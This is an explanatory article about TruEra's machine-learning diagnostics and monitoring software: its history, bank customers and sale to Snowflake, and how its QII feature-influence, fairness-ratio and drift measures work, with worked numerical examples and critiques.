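# TruEra Diagnostics and TruEra Monitoring: software for testing, explaining and monitoring machine learning models

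## What TruEra sold, who used it and what became of it

TruEra was a software company in Redwood City, California, that sold tools for checking the quality of machine learning models, mainly to banks and insurers. Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Will Uppington founded it in 2019 and launched it publicly in August 2020, under the spelling Truera. Its two main products were TruEra Diagnostics, which data scientists used to test and explain a model while building it, and TruEra Monitoring, which they used to watch the model once it was in use. In May 2024 the cloud data company Snowflake agreed to buy the platform.

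### Models, scores and splits

A machine learning model is a formula that a computer program derives from past cases. Suppose a bank wants to use one to decide on personal loans. It collects records of 100,000 old loans, each showing what the bank knew about the applicant (income, existing debt, years in the current job) and whether the applicant repaid. Each input, such as income, is called a feature. A learning algorithm searches for a formula that uses the features to predict default well. For a new applicant, the model outputs a number called the model score, such as 0.08 for an 8% chance of default. The bank makes the lending decision in a separate step. If it lends to everyone with a score below 0.10, this applicant gets the loan.

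A model can memorise the cases it learned from, so the bank judges it on loans kept out of training. The bank divides its old loans into fixed portions, called splits, and might train the model on 70,000 loans and keep 30,000 as test data. The usual measure is accuracy on the test split. Another common measure is AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid.

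A model can have high test accuracy and still work badly. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is right 95% of the time but useless. Overall accuracy can also hide poor results for one group. If 1,000 of the 30,000 test borrowers carry very large balances, and the model is right about 60% of them and 97% of the rest, its overall accuracy is still 95.8%, even though it fails on the people who can cost the bank the most. TruEra used a similar example in its launch post, credit card customers with high balances.

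The test loans are also old, and conditions change. Many models trained on data from before the Covid-19 pandemic were performing poorly by the summer of 2020. The loans also cover only people whom the bank accepted. Rayid Ghani, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in American Banker's *Standard Chartered tests AI to size up young borrowers* that if a bank has never lent to a certain kind of person, a model built on its records cannot show that such people repay. Nor can a bank tell from test accuracy why the model refused a particular applicant, or whether it turns down women more often than men.

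TruEra's founders defined model quality as more than accuracy. They also included explainability, fairness, the likelihood that a model will perform as well in the real world as in tests, the confidence attached to its predictions, and how well it fits the work around it. That fit matters, for example, when a lender sends borderline applicants to human underwriters, who have to work with the model's score and may reject the model if they cannot follow its reasoning.

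### From Carnegie Mellon to the product line

Datta was a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and Sen earned his doctorate there. In 2014 they began researching how to explain the output of machine learning models, which led to Quantitative Input Influence (QII), a method for measuring how much each feature contributes to a prediction. According to insideHPC's *Truera Launches Model Intelligence Platform to Solve Machine Learning's Black Box Problem*, Uppington had led product and customer teams at an earlier startup, where he saw how hard it was to sell models that nobody could explain. The venture capital firm Greylock led a first funding round of $5.1 million, and the team spent 14 months building a product with a small group of trial customers.

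That product, the Model Intelligence Platform of August 2020, ran on a customer's own servers or private cloud. It examined models that customers had built with other software, provided that the software let TruEra send in cases and read off predictions. Its core was an explanation engine called AI.Q. TruEra had built tools around the engine for diagnosing a model, comparing candidate models, commenting on charts, monitoring, and keeping a record for reviewers and auditors. TruEra called AI.Q the fastest and most accurate explanation technology for business use, but it put off giving details, and the launch post contains no measurements.

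TruEra launched TruEra Monitoring as a separate product on 2 June 2021. According to SiliconANGLE's *TruEra launches TruEra Monitoring to accurately debug AI in production* (2021), its selling point was that it would both alert a team when a model's behaviour changed and trace the change to a cause, so that data scientists wasted less time on false alarms. Uppington argued that most organisations tested models before release but had no effective way of monitoring them afterwards.

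On 25 October 2022, TruEra (2022) released Diagnostics 2.0, which returned the company's focus to the development stage. The main addition was an automated test harness, which runs a set of checks on every model and model version without anyone starting each check by hand. The release also added a leaderboard for comparing models, a search for groups of cases with high error, and checks on the quality of input data. TruEra billed the harness as the first of its kind, and Uppington compared AI development to business software development before automated testing became routine.

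TruEra's last change of direction was towards large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It first published TruLens, a free open-source library for evaluating applications built on these models, and later added a commercial product. It also promoted the "RAG Triad", three checks for applications that retrieve documents before they answer. The company called its platform "Model Intelligence" in 2020, "AI Quality" in 2021 and "AI Observability" by 2023, which can confuse people looking for its documentation.

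### The Standard Chartered pilot

The most detailed public account of the software in use concerns Standard Chartered, an international bank based in London. Until 2019 the bank had based all its lending decisions on credit bureau data and traditional techniques such as logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight that an analyst can read directly. It then looked for a better way to assess young customers, particularly in countries such as India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, where many people in their early twenties were applying for a first card or loan. Credit bureaus had little data on these applicants. Sam Kumar, the bank's head of analytics and data management, gave the example of a 22-year-old who has only used credit cards in a parent's name.

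Machine learning was expected to make better predictions from such patchy records, though its models would be somewhat harder to understand. The bank considered three vendors and ran proofs of concept over six to eight months. Kumar told American Banker that it chose TruEra because the company shared its values on fair decisions, had staff who understood the regulation of AI transparency, and had done impressive academic research. He also said in InformationWeek's *Unmasking the Black Box Problem of Machine Learning* that the bank needed a tool that would work alongside its machine learning platform, which it did not want to replace.

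In *Partnering with Truera to tackle unjust bias in AI assisted decision making*, a press release of 4 August 2020, Standard Chartered describes the pilot, which concerned a challenger model for credit decisions. A challenger is a candidate that a bank tests against its current model. This one used traditional data and alternative data that clients had agreed to share. TruEra's software identified which features drove the risk score. It could also look for proxies, which are features that seem neutral but track race or gender closely enough to reintroduce a bias the bank meant to exclude. Standard Chartered does not consider gender, marital status, religion or race when assessing applicants, but Kumar acknowledged that buying patterns, for instance, can correlate with gender.

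The most concrete finding, which Kumar described in an interview with InformationWeek, was that the bank could remove 20 to 30 of the model's roughly 140 pieces of data without material effect. Kumar also expected the removal to reduce some potential systemic biases. This is plausible, because a feature that adds nothing to the prediction could still act as a proxy for a protected characteristic or leave a gap in some applicants' files. But the bank did not publish what it counted as a material effect or any measure of bias before or after the change.

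It gave even less detail about business results. The bank had been testing its new models for 12 months in one undisclosed country. Kumar reported that default levels were similar to past levels and that the bank had begun to approve some clients it would once have rejected. He declined to give specific numbers, so the default rate and the number of extra approvals remain unknown. Twelve months is also a short time to judge loans that may run for years. Even if the results held up, they would mainly reflect the bank's new models and new data, and nobody published a comparison that isolates what TruEra's analysis added.

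The two companies also described the outcome somewhat differently. TruEra wrote at its launch that the bank's model risk team had used the platform and got the assurance it needed to support moving the models into production. That same month, the bank described a pilot and said it planned to develop the software further and explore other uses for it. A year later, TruEra (2021) listed Standard Chartered among the customers where its products were in deployment.

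### Other customers, partners and advisers

HaystaqDNA, an American firm that builds predictive models for political campaigns and marketers, appeared as a Diagnostics customer in TruEra's press release announcing version 2.0. Blake Silberberg, its vice president of media analytics, said that the firm ran a large number of models and that automated testing across all of them was critical. His testimonial shows that a customer outside banking valued the product, but it was published by the vendor and includes no figures.

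Intel's *TruEra's Model Observability Solution Helps a Major European Bank Deploy Trusted AI*, a two-page case study from October 2023, describes an unnamed bank that wanted to deploy hundreds of models for purposes such as fraud prevention and loan processing. The bank chose TruEra after evaluating several products, and according to Intel it then tested, approved and deployed models faster. It also used the dashboards to win over business experts with little technical background. The case study includes the much-repeated claim that TruEra saves "up to 30%" of the effort of testing and internal review. This figure deserves little weight because it is a maximum, it came from TruEra, and it refers to TruEra's customers in general rather than this bank. Intel stated in a footnote that it does not control third-party data. The only person Intel quoted by name was TruEra's own head of financial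 services.

The longest list of customers comes from the TruEra founders' farewell post of May 2024, in which they thanked eight by name: Standard Chartered, the power company AES, the publisher HarperCollins, Zurich Insurance, Haystaq, the data centre operator Equinix, Union Bank and KBC, a Belgian banking and insurance group. They added that other customers, from the Fortune and Global 500 rankings, did not wish to be named. Except for Standard Chartered and Haystaq, the post lists the named customers without details of which product they used or for how long.

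TruEra claimed insurance customers from the start but didn't name one until the sale, when it named Zurich. In July 2021 it had announced a major insurance initiative without identifying a customer. That announcement featured David Marock, a former chief executive of the insurance services company Charles Taylor, whom TruEra had hired as a senior adviser. Neither Marock nor Charles Taylor was a customer.

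Other roles mentioned in TruEra's publicity are also easy to confuse. The founders described Intel, Nvidia, HPE and Amazon as partners. TruEra staff sat on advisory boards for the Bank of England and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, but this does not mean that either institution bought or endorsed the software. The company also used labels loosely, counting Standard Chartered among its "Fortune 100 customers" in 2021 although that ranking covers only American companies.

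### The sale to Snowflake

Snowflake (2024) announced the deal on 22 May 2024 with its quarterly results. It intended to acquire "certain technology assets" from TruEra and hire key employees, not buy the whole company. SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake ups its revenue forecast and buys AI observability firm TruEra* (2024) put the number of employees at 37, including the three founders. In the call recorded in MarketBeat's *Snowflake Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), Snowflake's finance chief, Mike Scarpelli, said there were approximately 35 employees and described them as part of the company's hiring for AI.

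The companies did not disclose a price, and Snowflake's later accounts do not settle it. The note on business combinations in Snowflake's *2025 Annual Report and Proxy* (2025) does not mention TruEra, but it lists two unnamed private companies that Snowflake bought during the year for a total of $19.2 million in cash. TruEra may be one of them. More than half of the goodwill from those two purchases is tax-deductible, which is typical when a buyer acquires assets rather than shares, but this is only a hint about how the deals were structured. If TruEra was one of the two companies, Snowflake paid less than half of the roughly $43 million that investors had put into it.

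Snowflake wanted a way for its customers to check the AI applications they build on its platform. It mentioned evaluating language-model applications first and monitoring conventional models second. VentureBeat noted at the time that it was unclear how the technology would fit into the platform. Neither company said in its announcement whether Diagnostics and Monitoring would stay on sale or who would honour existing customers' contracts. There is no public sign that either product continued separately, and no public account of what Standard Chartered, Zurich or the other customers used afterwards.

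Snowflake offers comparable functions in 2026. Snowflake's *ML Observability* documentation describes monitors that track a model's performance, its drift (changes over time in its inputs or outputs) and the number of predictions it makes. The monitors can also show performance separately for segments of the data. They cover models that predict quantities and models that sort cases into two or more classes. They work on models that customers deploy through Snowflake's own registry, whereas TruEra had marketed its software as independent of any one platform. Snowflake's machine learning library also provides charts of SHAP values. SHAP is widely used open-source software that divides a prediction among the features behind it, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit.

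None of this proves that Snowflake's software contains TruEra's code. Snowflake already had machine learning tools before the deal, and any company can build on SHAP. SiliconANGLE, citing the trade publication InfoWorld, reported that TruLens was probably not among the assets Snowflake bought. The versions of TruLens that TruEra had published were open source, so they remained free to use either way.

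## How the platform measured the influence of each feature

When a model turns down a loan applicant, the bank may have to explain which features counted against that person. TruEra's software used a method called QII to calculate each feature's influence on a prediction. The influence is the part of the difference between that prediction and the average prediction for a comparison group that QII attributes to the feature. TruEra also used influences in some of its fairness and drift measures.

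### Replacing features and measuring the change

QII dates from a 2016 paper by Datta, Sen and Zick, *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. Its main example is a moving company that uses a model to choose staff. The model's inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. Suppose the model approves 20% of female applicants. An analyst gives every woman a random value for gender, runs the model again and gets the same approval rate. When the analyst randomises lifting ability instead, women's hiring rises by 20%. The model therefore relies on lifting ability, and gender merely correlates with its decisions.

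Changing one feature at a time can miss a feature's influence. If a model approves only older people with high incomes, changing just the age or just the income of a young person with a low income does not change the decision. In a test on census data, Datta and colleagues found that for more than half of 19,537 people, no feature had any influence by itself. QII therefore also replaces sets of features together.

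The calculation needs a case to explain, x, and comparison data, such as the records of all approved applicants. For a set of features S, the software takes the values of those features from a comparison case, keeps the applicant's own values for the rest, and runs the model f. It does the same with the other comparison cases and averages the scores. The influence of the set, v(S), is the drop from the applicant's original score to that average:

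v(S) = f(x) − average of f(x with the features in S replaced)

A feature's marginal contribution to S is the extra drop when the software replaces that feature as well. The size of this extra drop depends on which features are already in S, so QII averages it with the Shapley formula:

φ(i) = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φ(i) is the influence of feature i, n is the number of features, and s is the number of features in S. The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all n! orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

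Take a model that scores creditworthiness from 0 to 1 as 0.2 + 0.3I + 0.1D + 0.4ID, where I = 1 means high income and D = 1 means low debt. An applicant with I = D = 1 scores 1.0, and a comparison case with I = D = 0 scores 0.2. With two features there are only two orders of replacement:

| Order of replacement | Score at each step | Credit to income | Credit to debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
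| Debt, then income | 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The term 0.4ID raises the score only when income is high and debt is low, so the formula splits it equally between the two features. Income's influence is its own 0.3 plus 0.2, or 0.5, and debt's is its own 0.1 plus 0.2, or 0.3. The two influences add up to 0.8, the whole gap between the scores.

### Properties and computing cost

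TruEra's *Understanding Quantitative Input Influence (QII)* lists five properties of these influences:

- The influences for a case add up to its prediction minus the average prediction for the comparison data.
- A feature that the model does not use has zero influence.
- Two features that the model treats identically have equal influence.
- If a feature's value changes so that the prediction rises whatever the other features are, its influence rises too.
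- If a prediction is a weighted sum of two other predictions, its influences are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The third property also requires the two features to have equal values in the applicant's record and equal values in the comparison case. TruEra left out this condition, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) state in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. It is needed because, if a score is I + D, the model treats both features identically, but income gets all the credit for an applicant with I = 1 and D = 0 compared with a case where both are 0.

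The founders were once sceptical of the last property. In 2016 Datta and colleagues wrote that additivity, a closely related requirement, made little intuitive sense for measuring influence. They instead justified the Shapley value with a theorem showing that it is the only rule with the sum, equal-treatment and monotonicity properties.

Exact calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of features grows. Two features form four sets, and each extra feature doubles the number. Standard Chartered's pilot model had roughly 140 pieces of data, which would form about 1.4 × 10^42 sets. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) points out that QII takes a lot of computation, both to value each set and to average over the sets.

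TruEra's software therefore estimated influences from random samples. The precision depends on the number of samples, not the size of the dataset. About 740 samples are enough to estimate an average of values between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, according to the bound that Datta and colleagues used. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. For linear and tree-based models, the software could also use the model's structure to save time.

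Analysts could average the influences over many cases to rank a model's features, or plot them against the feature's values. In one TruEra example, a higher ratio of debt to income raised predicted default risk, as expected, but at very high ratios the influence turned negative. The company traced this to training records with wrong labels. Analysts can use an influence plot to find a data error like this, which they would miss if they looked only at an accuracy figure. TruEra did not publish how many records were wrong or how much correcting them helped.

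### How QII differed from SHAP

TruEra's platform offered both QII and SHAP, which also estimates Shapley values. According to TruEra's *Choosing an Influence Algorithm*, SHAP was available to every user because it is free, while QII required a licence.

The main theoretical difference between QII and SHAP is how they define a feature's absence. QII is interventional, meaning that it fills in the missing values from comparison data without regard to the features it keeps. SHAP's original definition is conditional, meaning that it averages the model's predictions over cases that share the values of the features it keeps, so the combinations stay realistic. But a conditional method can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example of a model that squares one feature, y, and doesn't use another, x. In their data, an unusually high x always comes with an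 unusually high y. For a case where both are 5, the conditional method gives each feature half of the credit, while an interventional method gives x none.

TruEra oversimplified this contrast in its marketing. In TruEra's *Can your approach to machine learning explainability pass these 4 key tests?*, Sen, Datta and a colleague described TreeSHAP, the SHAP variant for tree-based models, as a conditional method. But TreeSHAP also has an interventional mode that takes comparison data, and TruEra used that mode in its own benchmark. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent TreeSHAP releases use the interventional approach by default. KernelSHAP, the variant for any type of model, also fills in missing values from comparison data. In practice, QII and SHAP often estimated the same quantity but differed in speed, precision and the outputs they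 could explain.

An explanation can change depending on whether it covers the model's score or the decision based on that score. Suppose the bank in the earlier example approves everyone with a score of at least 0.4. High income alone gives a score of 0.5 and low debt alone gives 0.3, so approval depends only on income. An explanation of the decision therefore attributes it entirely to income, although debt accounted for 0.3 of the 0.8 gap in scores. QII and KernelSHAP could explain such decisions directly, but TreeSHAP could not.

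### TruEra's benchmark

TruEra published a benchmark with its code, so this performance claim is the easiest of the company's to test. The benchmark used credit data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, and one XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of 100 small decision trees. TruEra explained 20 cases with each method except KernelSHAP, which it ran on only 10 because it was slow. The table gives the results with 5,000 comparison rows. The error for a case is the sum, over all features, of the absolute differences from the "true" influences. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability to the probability of its opposite.

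| Method | Seconds per case, probabilities | Error, probabilities | Error, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 21.85 | 0.020 | 0.075 |
| TruEra, any model | 0.065 | 0.016 | 0.085 |
| TruEra, tree models | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.079 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.004 | 0.077 | 0.358 |

TruEra's black-box method, which works on any model, was about 335 times as fast as KernelSHAP with similar accuracy. Much of the difference comes from the settings, because KernelSHAP tested 1,000 feature sets against each of the 5,000 comparison rows, or about 5 million combinations per case, while TruEra drew 3,000 samples. With 500 comparison rows, KernelSHAP took 2.4 seconds, and with a single row it was slightly faster than TruEra's method. KernelSHAP was also slightly more accurate than both TruEra methods on log-odds with 5,000 rows, though on half as many cases.

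TreeSHAP was about four times as fast as TruEra's tree method, which contradicts the founders' statement in their article that QII was significantly faster than TreeSHAP. But TreeSHAP was less accurate here. The software used at most 100 comparison rows, however many TruEra supplied. This limit explains its errors on log-odds, because it was exact with a single row. The limit cannot explain its error on probabilities, which remained at 0.110 even with one row. TruEra attributed that error to the curved relationship between log-odds and probabilities, which TreeSHAP handles only approximately.

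The "true" values for probabilities came from TruEra's own tree method, run with 3 million samples instead of 3,000, so a systematic fault in that method would not show up as an error. KernelSHAP provides a partial check, because other people wrote it and its results were close to the reference. The reference values were probably about right, but a test on one small model and 20 cases is too small to show how the methods compare in general.

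TruEra has since lost part of its advantage to free software. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) confirms that the standard SHAP package becomes impractical with large comparison data. Nadel and Wettenstein solved this for tree-based models in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), with an exact algorithm that explained 3 million cases against 5 million comparison rows in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. The algorithm adds up values from the trees. For a model like TruEra's, this gives log-odds, so the algorithm does not by itself remove the difficulty with probabilities.

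### The Bank of England's mortgage study

*Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, August 2019), a Bank of England working paper, is the best-known application of QII in finance. It used QII to explain a machine learning model that predicts mortgage defaults. Two of its four authors, Datta and Sen, founded TruEra that same year, so the paper is not an independent evaluation of the method, although its catalogue entry gives their affiliation as Carnegie Mellon. The Bank publishes its staff working papers as research in progress, to encourage debate.

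The researchers built the model from data on 6 million UK mortgages and compared it with a simple linear model. They calculated influences for thousands of individual loans and averaged them. Important drivers of default included the interest rate and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan divided by the property's value), which is consistent with earlier research in economics. On the Bank's staff blog, Jung and Bracke added that the age of the mortgage was the most important driver in both models. The two models had similar drivers overall, with few exceptions, such as the greater importance of the interest rate in one of them.

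The averages hid so much variation between groups of loans that the authors sorted the explanations into clusters. The plot of how the interest rate changed the predicted risk was a straight line for the linear model but a scattered band of points for the machine learning model. Jung and Bracke warned that nobody can extend such a pattern to new conditions, such as an interest rate of 10%, without testing the model on them. They concluded that explanations of complex models will always be approximate. The study shows that QII can give sensible results on a large, realistic problem, but it did not measure whether the explanations helped a bank make better decisions.

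### Correlated features and unrealistic cases

TruEra's documentation states that QII accounts for correlated inputs and also that it "breaks the correlation between features". These statements are compatible, because breaking the correlation keeps QII from mistaking a correlated feature for one the model relies on. In the moving company example, breaking the link between gender and lifting ability lets an analyst find out which one the model uses. However, QII does not keep combinations of features realistic. When it replaces several features together, it takes their values from the same comparison case, so the new values fit one another but may not fit the features it kept.

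In *Influence Sensitivity Plots Explained*, an article for TruEra, Lee describes a car insurance model that uses age, mileage and past accidents. Varying past accidents independently of age creates 16-year-old new drivers with past accidents. Lee presents this as a weakness of a rival type of chart and argues that QII does better because it averages over many sets of features. The averaging captures interactions between features, but it still includes these unrealistic drivers. Training data contains few or no such cases, so the model's scores for them may mean little.

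Conditional methods avoid this problem, but they are hard to estimate when there are many features. They can also attribute influence to features the model does not use, which would be a serious fault in a discrimination check, where the bank needs to know whether the model uses gender. QII suits that check better, while a conditional method is more useful for learning what information a feature carries about the outcome.

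Correlation between features can make rankings of their influence much less accurate. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) of the Bank of England created artificial datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features. They fitted four types of model and ranked the features with SHAP and three other methods, repeating the process 500 times. When the features were independent, the rankings almost matched the true order. When the median correlation was only about 0.20, typical agreement with the true order fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

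The "true" order in this test came from the formula that generated the data. A fitted model may use correlated features differently from that formula, and an accurate explanation of the model would then score badly. So the test is stronger evidence against treating influences as facts about borrowers than against using them to inspect a model. Cickovic and Serafino recommend explaining groups of related features together. QII allows this in principle because it defines an influence for any set of features.

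Switching methods may not make feature rankings stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are closely correlated. In one of its experiments, two features had slightly different true effects, but two versions of SHAP reversed their order 48% and 34% of the time. A bank that retrains its model could therefore see its list of main reasons change even when little else does.

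### The choice of comparison data

A feature's influence also depends on which cases the applicant is compared with. Suppose the bank in the earlier example adds a second comparison case, with high income and high debt (I = 1, D = 0) and a score of 0.5. The applicant has the same income as this case, so debt accounts for the whole 0.5 difference between their scores. Averaged over both comparison cases, income's influence falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and debt's rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Debt is now the main reason for the applicant's score, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed.

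TruEra treated the choice of comparison group as part of the method. To look for bias, its founders suggested asking why a model refused a woman compared with approved women, and then compared with approved men. Different questions need different comparison groups, but a bank that does not fix its group in advance could pick one that gives a convenient answer. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude from a survey of the field that every such method depends on assumptions of this kind, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

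### Misleading rankings

Some computer scientists object to Shapley values themselves. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. They give a small decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1, that outputs 0 when all four are 0. Features 2, 3 and 4 guarantee this output whatever the value of feature 1, yet feature 1 has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others.

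They then checked all 65,534 possible models with four such features, leaving out the two models that always give the same answer. In 62% of the models, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one case. This happened in about 10% of all cases. An irrelevant feature ranked first in only 1.9% of the models.

The large Shapley value in the example measures feature 1's average effect on the output. When feature 1 is 1, the tree always outputs 0, and when feature 1 is 0, the tree outputs 1 in three cases out of eight. A value of 0 therefore makes an output of 1 more likely on average, but in the example the other three features guarantee an output of 0. Marques-Silva and Huang ask which features guaranteed the result. An applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan may well want to know the same thing, and a bar chart of influences could then mislead them.

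This dispute continues in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), which gives examples where the only relevant feature gets a score of zero. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the fault to valuing each set of features by average predictions. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva look for a repair that would keep the Shapley formula. QII also values sets by average predictions, so the objection applies to it.

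### Influence, causes and usefulness

The inventors of QII called it a causal measure because it changes a model's inputs and observes the effect on the output. If income has an influence of 0.5, changing the income field would change the score, but a pay rise would not necessarily make the borrower more likely to repay. QII also does not account for the effects of one feature on another, such as when a pay rise lets someone reduce their debts. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) describes a method that can include these indirect effects, but it requires a map of which features cause which others. Cickovic and Serafino note that most practical projects have no such map.

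Even a correct explanation may not improve decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed eight versions of Shapley explanations to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases in total. One version filled in missing features the same way QII does. None made the reviewers more accurate than they were with no explanation, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. The study did not test TruEra's software, but it suggests that a bank should measure its reviewers' accuracy before assuming that influence charts help them.

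## How it tested fairness, detected drift and compared models

TruEra's software compared sets of cases to help a bank check, for example, whether its model refused women more often than men or still worked a year after launch. A bank could not determine either from the influences behind a single refusal. The fairness tests compared two groups of people, the drift tests compared two datasets (usually from different periods), and the model comparisons ran several models on the same data.

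### The disparate impact ratio

To test fairness, an analyst chose a protected group, such as women. According to TruEra's *Fairness* documentation, the software compared that group with the rest of the population unless the analyst picked a specific comparison group. It then calculated the disparate impact ratio, which is the protected group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the comparison group's rate.

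If a model approves 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio of their approval rates is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. TruEra's usual accepted range was 0.8 to 1.25, so this model fails. The upper limit is 1 / 0.8, so swapping the two groups does not change the result. In this example, the swapped ratio is 1.33, which is also outside the range. Analysts could set other limits.

The lower limit comes from the four-fifths rule in American hiring guidelines of 1978. TruEra's *Important Concepts* explains that the usual procedure compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. TruEra's default compares each group with everyone else, which can give a different result. Suppose three equally large groups have approval rates of 50%, 38% and 30%. The middle group fails when compared with the highest group, with a ratio of 0.76, but passes when compared with everyone else, whose combined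 rate is 40%, with a ratio of 0.95.

The rule is a convention from employment law, and a lender's legal position depends on other rules that are now changing. The US Federal Trade Commission, like other federal agencies, has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). In October 2026 two organisations sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for removing or narrowing three protections in its fair-lending regulation, according to a press release from one of the groups representing the plaintiffs (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

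### What a passed ratio leaves open

A model can pass with a ratio of exactly 1 and still treat one group much worse. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 50 in each group would repay. The model approves 40 men, including 36 who would repay, and 40 women, including only 24 who would repay. It therefore approves 72% of the creditworthy men but only 48% of the creditworthy women. TruEra's *Fairness Metrics* lists 18 measures for models that sort cases into classes, and several would reveal this difference. But calculating those measures requires data on who repaid, which a lender never gets for the people it refused.

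The ratio also does not reflect sample size. If a model approves 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, the ratio is again 0.75, and approving one more of the women would raise it to 1.

Analysts also had to check which outcome the ratio was based on. TruEra defined it by the share of cases that a model assigns to class 1, which in many credit models means default. In the example with 30% and 40% approval, the ratio of predicted defaults would be 70% / 60% = 1.17, which passes. The project settings included an interpretation of the score, and a mistake there could hide the disparity.

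The result also depends on the approval threshold. With a looser threshold, the same model might approve 72% of women and 80% of men, for a ratio of 0.90. With a very strict one, it might approve 3% of women and 6% of men, for a ratio of 0.50, even though the gap is only three percentage points. TruEra's software plotted the ratio across all thresholds and shaded the range of accepted ratios. An analyst could use the chart to find a threshold that passes, but moving the threshold also changes how many loans the bank makes and how much risk it takes, and it doesn't change how the model ranks applicants.

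### Dividing a score gap among features

When a model failed, the software ranked the features by their contribution to the disparity. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, higher is better, and men average 0.60 and women 0.52. If the average score of the comparison data is 0.50, each group's mean score is 0.50 plus the sum of its mean influences:

| Feature | Mean influence, men | Mean influence, women | Contribution to gap |
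|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Working hours | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Existing debt | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

When the analyst subtracts one group's mean from the other's, the 0.50 cancels and only the differences in influence remain. They add up to the gap of 0.08, provided that the software explains both groups against the same comparison data. The analyst has to keep the signs when adding the differences, because debt narrows the gap here and the absolute values would add up to 0.10.

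TruEra also offered the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which one group's values must change to match the other's. For two groups of equal size, the analyst can sort each group's values, pair them in order and average the differences. If four men score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and four women score 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the differences are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.05. Both groups have a mean of 0.5, so comparing means would miss this disparity.

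Although Wasserstein contributions can help rank features, they do not always add up to the distance between the groups' scores. If income and debt both have zero influence for every man, while for every woman income adds 0.1 and debt subtracts 0.1, all the scores are equal and the distance is zero, yet each feature has a contribution of 0.1. The sum of the contributions can also be too small. For example, the two influences might be both +0.1 or both −0.1 for each man, but one +0.1 and the other −0.1 for each woman. If each sign is equally common, each feature's influences have the same distribution in both groups, so its contribution is zero. But the men's scores are all 0.2 above or below average and the women's are all average, so the distance is 0.2.

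A breakdown of the score gap does not fully explain a gap in approvals either. If the threshold is 0.50, a feature that raises men's scores from 0.80 to 0.90 widens the score gap without changing any decision. A feature that lowers women's scores from 0.51 to 0.49 has a fifth of that effect on scores but turns those approvals into refusals. Contributions calculated for the decision itself, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, would add up to the ten-point gap between the 30% and 40% approval rates, but not to their ratio of 0.75.

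### Proxies and disparity in the data

TruEra's tutorial *How to Measure and Debug Unfair Bias in ML* uses a credit example in which an analyst repairs a model in three steps. The first version failed the ratio test on all four data splits. In the New York records, the rate of good outcomes was 12.42 percentage points lower for women than for men. In California the difference was 10.76 points, so the analyst retrained the model on Californian data. The retrained model had a better ratio but still failed on every split.

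Sex was the largest contributor to the remaining disparity. The analyst removed it from the model's inputs but kept it separately in the dataset because the fairness test still needed it. This third version passed the test on one of the four splits. Weekly working hours and occupation had become proxies for sex and accounted for nearly 70% of the disparity. This figure probably describes the gap in scores rather than approvals, because TruEra defined contributions for gaps in model output. The analyst then rebalanced the training data to remove the difference in outcomes between men and women, and the fourth version passed on all four splits.

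TruEra concluded that a model can be made fair without losing performance, because the fairest version also had a higher AUC than the least fair one. One tutorial is weak evidence for this. The two versions differed in the state their data came from, whether they used sex as an input and how the data was balanced, so the comparison does not show which change raised the AUC. Rebalancing also assumes that the model should not learn the original difference in outcomes. That is reasonable if the records reflect past discrimination, but if they reflect real differences in repayment, rebalancing could make the model's predictions less accurate for one of the groups. The software could measure the disparity in the data, but a person had to judge whether it came from discrimination or from real differences.

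### Measuring drift

TruEra used the Wasserstein distance in its two original drift measures. Model Score Instability (MSI) is the distance between a model's scores on a baseline split, usually the training data, and its scores on later data. Feature Influence Instability (FII) is the distance between one feature's influences on the model's scores in the same two datasets. Raw input drift, by contrast, is a change in the feature's values, whether or not they affect the model's scores.

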